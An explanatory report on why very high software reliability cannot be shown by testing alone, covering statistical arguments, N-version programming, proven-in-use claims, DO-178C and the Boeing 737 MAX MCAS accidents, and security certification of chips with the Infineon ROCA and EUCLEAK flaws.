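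In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated the testing time for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Just waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years on one computer and 114 years on 10,000, and they thought projects could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. Faster testing helps if the software is idle most of the time. A program that receives one input a month and handles it in a tenth of a second could process the required inputs in 16 days. Flight-control software reads ten or more inputs every second, so it has no idle time to skip.

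Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely the program is to survive its next stretch of use. They used Bayes' theorem, which combines a starting belief with new evidence, and began from a kind of ignorance in which every failure rate is equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving t more is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million.

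They admitted that nobody really starts with that belief, so they also worked out what an engineer would have to believe before the test. In one example, the test covered 1,000 hours, and the goal was to be 50 per cent sure that the program would last a million hours. The engineer had to start out 46 per cent sure, so the test added only four percentage points.

A good record with the same development method might support such a belief, but only weakly. If a method has met the target on all n previous projects, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of missing the target on the eleventh project is still one in twelve. Somebody would also have to establish that the first ten programs met the 10⁻⁹ target.

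### Finding and fixing faults

Most projects find faults during testing and fix them. Reliability-growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how often the corrected program will fail. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their target was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend held, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach it, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the projected time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

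The faults that cause the most failures turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them makes less difference. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Most reliability growth models also assume that fixes work, but a fix that introduces a new fault can leave the program worse than before, and no model can put a limit on how much worse.

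### Several versions and a vote

Hardware engineers get very low failure rates from ordinary parts by installing several and letting them vote. N-version programming applies the idea to software: separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, two fail together on about

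3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

of runs. At one run per second, that makes roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, from programs that testers could each check in 53 days. Without independence, Butler and Finelli note, the failure probability for that hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on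 a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, but on some inputs as many as eight failed together. On average, a program failed on 700 inputs in a million. If failures had been independent, a majority in a group of three would have failed on about 1.5 inputs in a million, but the researchers reported 40. Voting therefore cut failures about seventeenfold, but assuming independence would have understated the failure rate by a factor of about 27.

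Some inputs are harder than others. If one program gets an input wrong, that input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to get it wrong too, even if the two programmers worked separately. Different faults can make both programs fail on the same input, and many of the joint failures came from mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of the programs.

Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate, dismissed the work as the product of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and his former students said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a system has failed only if the wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less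 often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the UCLA study cited against them had not tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had also run 20 programs on 921,000 inputs, and it too rejected independence.

The reply is convincing on the statistics. The objection about agreeing answers has some merit where a safe state exists. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and if they disagree, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. A program that has to keep flying the aircraft can't disconnect. The experiment also used only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that their results applied beyond it, so the experiment doesn't give a correction factor for other software.

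Experiments can show that mediocre programs do not fail independently, but even a better experiment could not establish independence for excellent ones. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, which is about a thousand times more often than independence would predict. A test lasting 100 years would still most likely record no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

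Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many programs from one specification. But the lower cost does not make the programs' failures independent.

### Proven in use

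A supplier without a long enough test may point to years of service, which engineers call a "proven in use" argument. An annex to IEC 61508 uses the same formula to give the hours needed. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) says that many developers just want to enter their numbers and read off a SIL.

In their main example, a client wants to use a real-time operating system in a SIL 3 function and has detailed logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. They reject the argument even though this is twice what the formula requires for a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3. The formula assumes independent trials with the same chance of failure, like tosses of one coin. An operating system carries information over from one moment to the next, so the only plausible trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down. The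 input to that trial is the full sequence of what the system received, including its timing, and such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice. For the argument to work, the client would have to show that the new use will produce the same sequences as the old, and they cannot see how anyone could show this. Even complete runs may not be independent, because Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers.

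Three conditions do most of the work in such arguments:

- **The usage must be the same.** Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's logs will probably leave that combination out. If it turns up now and then in the new application, the software will fail now and then.
- **The system must be unchanged.** *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the method, points out that even a claim of 10⁻⁵ takes nearly 500,000 hours on exactly one version, with no updates.
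- **Somebody must notice every failure.** The calculation is for zero failures, and one that nobody logged is enough to invalidate it.

To support a claim of such a low failure rate, the inputs in the old record must be of exactly the same kinds as those the software will now receive. If one input in a million is of a new kind that the software mishandles, it will fail on at least one input in a million, however long the old record is.

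Daniels and Tudor conclude that the statistical model is usually wrong for software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the date is an input to this program, so a record without a leap day provides no evidence about leap days. He is right about the mathematics, but engineers can only make sure the record includes the right dates if they know that the date matters. A long record is attractive mainly to people who don't know the software that well. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

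A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system comes much closer to meeting the conditions. It acts rarely, engineers can reset it completely after each use, and they have spent decades studying the situations it must handle. For a function like this, the formula uses demands instead of hours. At Sizewell B in England, the software-based protection system originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Reviewers then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind it. Some time after the reactor was licensed, testers confirmed the less strict figure with high confidence, which takes about 4,600 failure-free demands.

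### The record of airliners in service

Airliners have flown safely for decades with software that nobody could test to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Daniels and Tudor cite about 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. They say that in that time no airliner carrying passengers was lost because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly.

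This is strong evidence. As a rough calculation, suppose these aircraft have flown two billion hours in total, all with such software. With no losses, the average rate for all the software on an aircraft would be below 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99 per cent confidence. The count leaves out cases where the software did what a bad requirement specified, such as the A320 at Warsaw and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It also leaves out failures from which the crew recovered.

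Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive. They object that it became available only after massive use, while a regulator has to decide about a new aircraft before it carries anyone. To use the record for that decision, somebody would have to show that most of the individual systems met the target, and that they met it because they followed the standard. Cautious design, skilled companies or pilots who coped with failures could equally explain the record. Littlewood and Strigini also note that "30 years without a loss" is itself a statistical argument, although Daniels and Tudor reject statistics for most software.

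Daniels and Tudor would rely on formal methods, and cite a 2018 trial on automotive software with 48 planted errors. Engineers using a formal tool worked 60 to 80 per cent faster and found all 48, plus one that nobody had planted. But human reviewers also found all 48, so the trial is mainly evidence that the tool saves time.

### Faster tests and smaller claims

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held twenty years on. They said they had not set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can claim. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and cheap computers had moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. As the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the "oracle", the program that marks each answer right or wrong, can be trusted. Requirements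 had also become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B's whole protection system.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that cheap computing makes it practical to run millions of tests. Ashmore's team at a British defence laboratory tested a control algorithm that was already in use, running 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine could run the 4.6 million tests needed to support a claim of one failure in a million demands in under eight minutes. In a day, it could try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, so no statistics would be needed.

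The oracle took most of the time. Without it, each core ran about a million cases per second. A program that reads ten inputs a second would receive about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ of them in 4.6 billion hours. At Ashmore's slower rate, 10,000 cores could run that many cases in less than two years, so the number of tests is now feasible for a small program. But a real flight-control program remembers earlier inputs, so the tests would have to be realistic flights instead of single inputs, and testers would need to know how often each rare situation occurs in the air.

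Even a rough estimate of how likely software is to fail can improve a design. Ashmore imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup with 10⁻². If engineers enter an absurdly low figure for the software, as some do, C looks like the weak point. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and backup both fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴. That is ten times the figure for C, so the money should go to improving the software or its backup.

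### Adding the chance that there are no faults

The remaining approach combines testing with other evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start with an expert who will say only one thing: "I am 99 per cent confident that this system fails less than once in 2,000 demands." They then assume the worst that is consistent with the statement. The 99 per cent goes on a failure probability of exactly 0.0005, and the other 1 per cent on certain failure:

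0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105

The expert's small doubt makes the result about twenty times worse than the claim. Fifty failure-free demands bring the figure down to 0.00057, because a system that always fails would have failed the first one. No amount of testing can bring it below 0.0005, because the expert never said the system might be better than that.

Assessors can get past this limit by asking how likely the program is to have no faults at all. If that probability is above zero, enough failure-free demands can bring the estimated chance of failure as low as anyone likes. The question also suits the evidence better, because reviews and proofs are meant to remove every fault. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard them as evidence of perfection rather than of any particular failure rate.

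The possibility that a program is perfect matters most over long periods. A program that is 90 per cent likely to be free of faults has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing. For the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a rate of 10⁻⁹ meant a one in ten chance of a catastrophe in 30 years, so a justified 90 per cent belief in perfection would give as much assurance. That belief is hard to justify, because the formula for development methods would require eight earlier programs known to be fault-free, and nobody can observe that a program has no faults. "Fault-free" also means only that the program does what its specification says, so the Warsaw software could have been classed as fault-free.

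Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby applied the idea to a system with two channels. As *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes it, a complex channel does the normal work, and a second one, simple enough that it may be perfect, can bring the system to a safe state. Engineers test the first for its failure rate and use proof and analysis to judge whether the second has any faults. The probability that both fail is then at most the product of the two figures, without the assumption about independent failures that Knight and Leveson disproved, because a perfect channel works on difficult inputs too. With 10⁻³ for each channel, and an allowance of 10⁻⁵ for mistakes that affect both, the total is about

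10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Nearly all of this comes from the allowance for mistakes that both teams share, such as misunderstanding the same requirement. The 10⁻⁵ is the lowest figure that the British nuclear industry lets anyone claim for such mistakes, and it does not come from testing.

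## DO-178C and the Boeing 737 MAX

Nobody can test airliner software enough to show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, so regulators approve it on other grounds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of a whole aircraft and does not certify its software separately. In its guidance, the FAA accepts DO-178C, a standard RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that the software is fit for that aircraft. European regulators accept the same text under the name ED-12C.

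Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a false sensor reading by pushing the nose down, largely as its requirements specified.

### From a hazard to a software level

Approval starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed, or acted when it should not. The severity of the outcome determines how rare the failure must be and how much checking the software needs.

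| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Noticeably more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
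| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. At level A, somebody other than the author has to verify 30 of the 71 objectives, and at level C only five. The number of objectives drops most at level D, where the developer no longer has to check the source code against the design.

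The hazard class also affects the hardware. Under FAA rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so designers must add a second sensor or computer if a hazard is classed as catastrophic, but not if it is classed as major.

### Tracing and configuration control

Suppose an airliner has ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing. One requirement might be that they extend when both main landing gears carry weight or the wheels are spinning. Developers break this into requirements detailed enough to code from, then write the code and the tests. They record links in both directions between the requirements, code and tests. They can then follow the links down from the requirements to find any that lack code or a test, and up from the code to find instructions with no corresponding requirement.

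Some detailed requirements, such as how often the program reads a sensor, don't come from a higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these "derived", and developers must report them to the people doing the safety assessment, who may see a hazard the developers missed.

Under configuration control, every requirement, source file and test result has a version number. Changing an approved set requires a recorded reason and a review of what else the change affects. Aviation tries to make the stability assumption true by tying each approval to one identified version of the software.

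### What structural coverage detects

Testers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

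The spoiler rule has the form "(A and B) or C", where A means that the left gear carries weight, B that the right gear does, and C that the wheels are spinning. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: left gear | B: right gear | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
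| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, only B between tests 1 and 3, and only C between tests 3 and 4, and the outcome changes each time. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, instead of the 2ⁿ needed to cover every combination, so ten conditions may need only 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B, but a program that checked only the left gear would pass both. It would fail test 3. MC/DC is good at finding ignored conditions, an "or" in place of an "and", and code that no requirement-based test reaches.

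MC/DC can still miss a fault in the logic. If a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", all four tests pass and achieve full MC/DC of the faulty program. A different, equally valid fourth test, with weight on the right gear only and the wheels spinning, would have caught the fault. Jackson called this kind of coverage extremely costly and said that studies had yet to substantiate its benefits.

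No choice of tests would reveal that the rule itself is wrong. If an aircraft touches down on one gear and its wheels aquaplane, the spoilers stay retracted, as required. The rule may need another condition, such as height above the runway, but there is no code for that condition, so the coverage tool cannot report it as untested.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The US accident investigation agency explains the change that mattered in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX had larger engines in redesigned housings, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. (The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls.)

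Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was mostly software. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

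Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS with more safeguards on a military tanker. That version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and disengaged when the pilot pulled back on the column.

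The safety analysis did not keep up with the redesign. At the FAA's request, experts from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions reviewed the certification as the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), states that Boeing analysed failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added low speeds, and the aircraft was approved with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of MCAS software after Revision C, because Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case. However, the NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 change and kept its classification the same.

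### How Boeing classified the hazard

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". In more extreme manoeuvres it was "hazardous", with a limit of 10⁻⁷. To meet that limit, Boeing counted a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in that way at the time:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system's own failure rate could therefore be a thousand times the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for such calculations.

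Neither class ruled out dependence on a single sensor. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. These sensors are exposed to birds and ground equipment. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

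The "major" rating depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would recognise an unwanted movement in one second and respond within three more. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which a pilot could easily correct. The full 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds. Boeing also assumed that the crew would trim the aircraft back to balance after each activation, so that several activations would be no worse than one.

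The four-second pilot response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study to support the figure and traced three of the four seconds to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in flight. The pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the other effects of that reading: conflicting speed and altitude displays, and a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

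Some people at Boeing had evidence against these assumptions. In a simulator session in November 2012, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", while another took about four. Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated this finding, but Boeing could find no record of sending them to the FAA. One slow response was enough to show that four seconds was not a safe upper limit, though not how often crews respond slowly. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". Six months later, another wrote that MCAS would shut down at once if the reading was faulty, but it had no such protection in either accident.

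The FAA was poorly placed to notice. US law lets it delegate checks to qualified employees of the manufacturer, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older trim system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. But according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the documents Boeing submitted did not describe the expansion.

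### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and it read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, the stick shaker went off at take-off, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem. The crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain reported the warning messages but did not mention the cutout switches.

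The following morning, another crew took off as Lion Air flight 610 with the same fault. They saw conflicting speeds and altitudes, and asked air traffic control for both. MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed back. They lowered the flaps, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes, and then raised them again. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

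According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. The report treated Boeing as the catalyst but concluded that the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions on the cutout switches to the flight manual. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the manuals with the FAA's permission.

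Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, and once the flaps were up MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this. MCAS acted again and he countered it, but the aircraft was still out of balance. The crew then used the cutout switches, as the new instructions said.

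This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so they had to keep pulling hard on the columns to hold the nose up. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the switches were probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 blamed MCAS for the crash and attributed the false sensor reading to electrical faults. American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor and that better handling by the crew could have saved the aircraft.

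The crews of the three flights responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumption. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure can produce, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a statement that there was a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what these crews experienced.

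### Did the standard fail?

The software did not fully meet its requirements. Boeing admitted in May 2019 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, because the display software wrongly tied it to an optional indicator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the final dives violated Boeing's own design requirements for MCAS. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in response to a high reading from one sensor, as its designers intended. The main failure was in the specification assumption, because the people who listed the hazards misjudged this one.

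Defenders of DO-178C can therefore argue that it worked as intended. It takes the requirements and the hazard class as given, and other guidance covers how to set them. For the MAX, that guidance was ARP4754A, a recommended practice for developing whole aircraft and their systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found numerous instances where Boeing's process did not meet ARP4754A's objectives. Some requirements could not be traced, and engineers recorded assumptions in separate memos instead of the requirements database. On this view, the industry should apply existing guidance.

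Critics can reply that DO-178C's 71 objectives cover questions that engineers know how to answer, but none covers the hardest one, which was how ordinary pilots would react to a false stall warning, conflicting instruments and a dropping nose. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS after the Lion Air crash and found no "noncompliances", according to a draft report. The chairman of the technical review wrote that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

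Classifying the hazard as catastrophic would have helped by ruling out dependence on one sensor. A stricter software level would not have helped, because even at level A, testers would have fed the program a high reading, checked that it moved the nose down, and recorded a pass.

The critics are right about the limits of the standard, but the MAX is weak evidence that the danger could not have been known. Boeing had a record of a test pilot responding slowly, and an engineer had asked the right question. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and in both accidents its reading differed from the first sensor's by 20 degrees or more. If MCAS had compared the two readings and switched itself off when they disagreed, nobody would have needed to know how quickly pilots respond to this failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended this kind of fault tolerance because some assumptions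 will remain unconfirmed.

### Changes in law and regulation

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA required simulator training. The FAA (2021) review lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the column.

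In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of a new critical feature, and it penalises managers who pressure employees doing checks for the FAA.

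Another clause barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system, which ranks warnings by urgency. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval at the deadline. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing improve the angle-of-attack system and give crews a way to silence false stall warnings.

In 2024, the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling risks. It also updated its main rule on system safety assessment that year, following proposals an advisory group made in the early 2000s. The industry had revised ARP4754A in 2023, but none of these changes altered DO-178C.

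In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In November 2025, he dismissed the criminal case at the government's request, after Boeing reached a new settlement worth $1.1 billion.

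### Other failures of airliner software

The clean record that Daniels and Tudor cite covers only lost aircraft, but airliner software has also caused dangerous incidents without the loss of an aircraft.

In October 2008, an Airbus A330 flown by Qantas pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units had sent angle-of-attack readings with brief false spikes. Airbus had developed the flight-control program under a predecessor of DO-178C and designed it to ignore such spikes, but when two arrived 1.2 seconds apart, the program accepted one of them. Nobody had foreseen that pattern, so having three units did not prevent the failure.

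In 2015, Boeing found in a laboratory test that a counter in the 787's generator controllers would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If all the controllers had been switched on at the same time, the aircraft could lose all its AC electrical power in flight. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals until Boeing corrected the software.

In October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and a month later about 6,000 aircraft needed urgent work. For most, the fix was to reinstall the previous software version.

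## Security certificates, flawed chips and the proved seL4 kernel

A chip in an identity card has to withstand people who want it to fail, whereas nobody was trying to cause the airliner failures. This changes what testing can establish. A fault triggered by one in a trillion random inputs will almost never affect an ordinary card user, but an attacker who knows about it can supply that input every time. Security certification therefore depends on somebody's judgement of what attackers know and can do.

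### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of computing products. The maker first defines the target of evaluation, the product or part of it that the certificate will cover, down to the version number and settings. The maker then writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should counter, the security functions that counter them, and what the maker assumes about the product's surroundings. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), a private laboratory checks the product against the security target and does its own tests and vulnerability analysis, while another body oversees the laboratory. The work can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

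There are seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs. Higher levels require more documents, more rigorous design work and a search for weaknesses that a stronger attacker could exploit.

| Level | Name in the standard | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
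| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Moderate |
| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | High |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

Evaluators rate an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and access to the product it requires. The vulnerability analysis has its own scale, AVA_VAN 1 to 5, and makers can buy a stricter analysis than their product's evaluation assurance level (EAL) requires. Smartcard makers often combine EAL4 or EAL5 with AVA_VAN 5, which tests resistance to attackers with "high" attack potential, and advertise the result as EAL4+ or EAL5+.

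A certificate therefore means that a laboratory found no practical way for an attacker of the stated strength to defeat the listed functions of one version of a product, configured as its manual instructs and used in the assumed surroundings. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of a version of Windows with an EAL4 certificate. The evaluation had assumed a well-managed, non-hostile community of users. A company that put this version on the open internet was using it outside the conditions of its certificate.

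### Two flaws in certified Infineon chips

Infineon, a German manufacturer, makes the security chips in many identity cards and login keys. Each chip holds a private key, which it uses to sign documents or prove the owner's identity. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. Whoever obtains the private key can impersonate the owner.

In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in Brno and their partners published ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's software library generated keys for RSA, a widely used signature and encryption method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and RSA is secure only if nobody can work out which two. Infineon's library chose primes with a special structure, which saved time on a slow chip. Only a small fraction of primes have this structure, and an attacker could use it to compute the private key from the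 public key with much less work than RSA should require. The keys otherwise worked normally, so no functional test would have failed.

The library was in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which Estonians use to sign contracts and vote online. Janovsky and colleagues reconstructed how the warning reached Estonia. On 20 June 2017, an affected Austrian provider filed an incident report that went to all EU member states. The report named two card products and a company that had built on the chip, but it did not name Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections. In November it suspended the cards' certificates until cardholders had replaced the keys.

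More than a hundred Common Criteria certificates refer to the two chip certificates behind the products in that report. This count excludes Estonia's card because it used a different certified chip with the same library. Each certificate covered one product, but many products shared the flawed library.

The EUCLEAK flaw became public in September 2024. The French security firm NinjaLab had found it in Infineon's code for ECDSA, another signature method. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, and the duration of one step, a modular inversion, varied slightly with that number. The chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the difference. Someone with physical access to the device and expensive equipment could recover the private key and copy the device.

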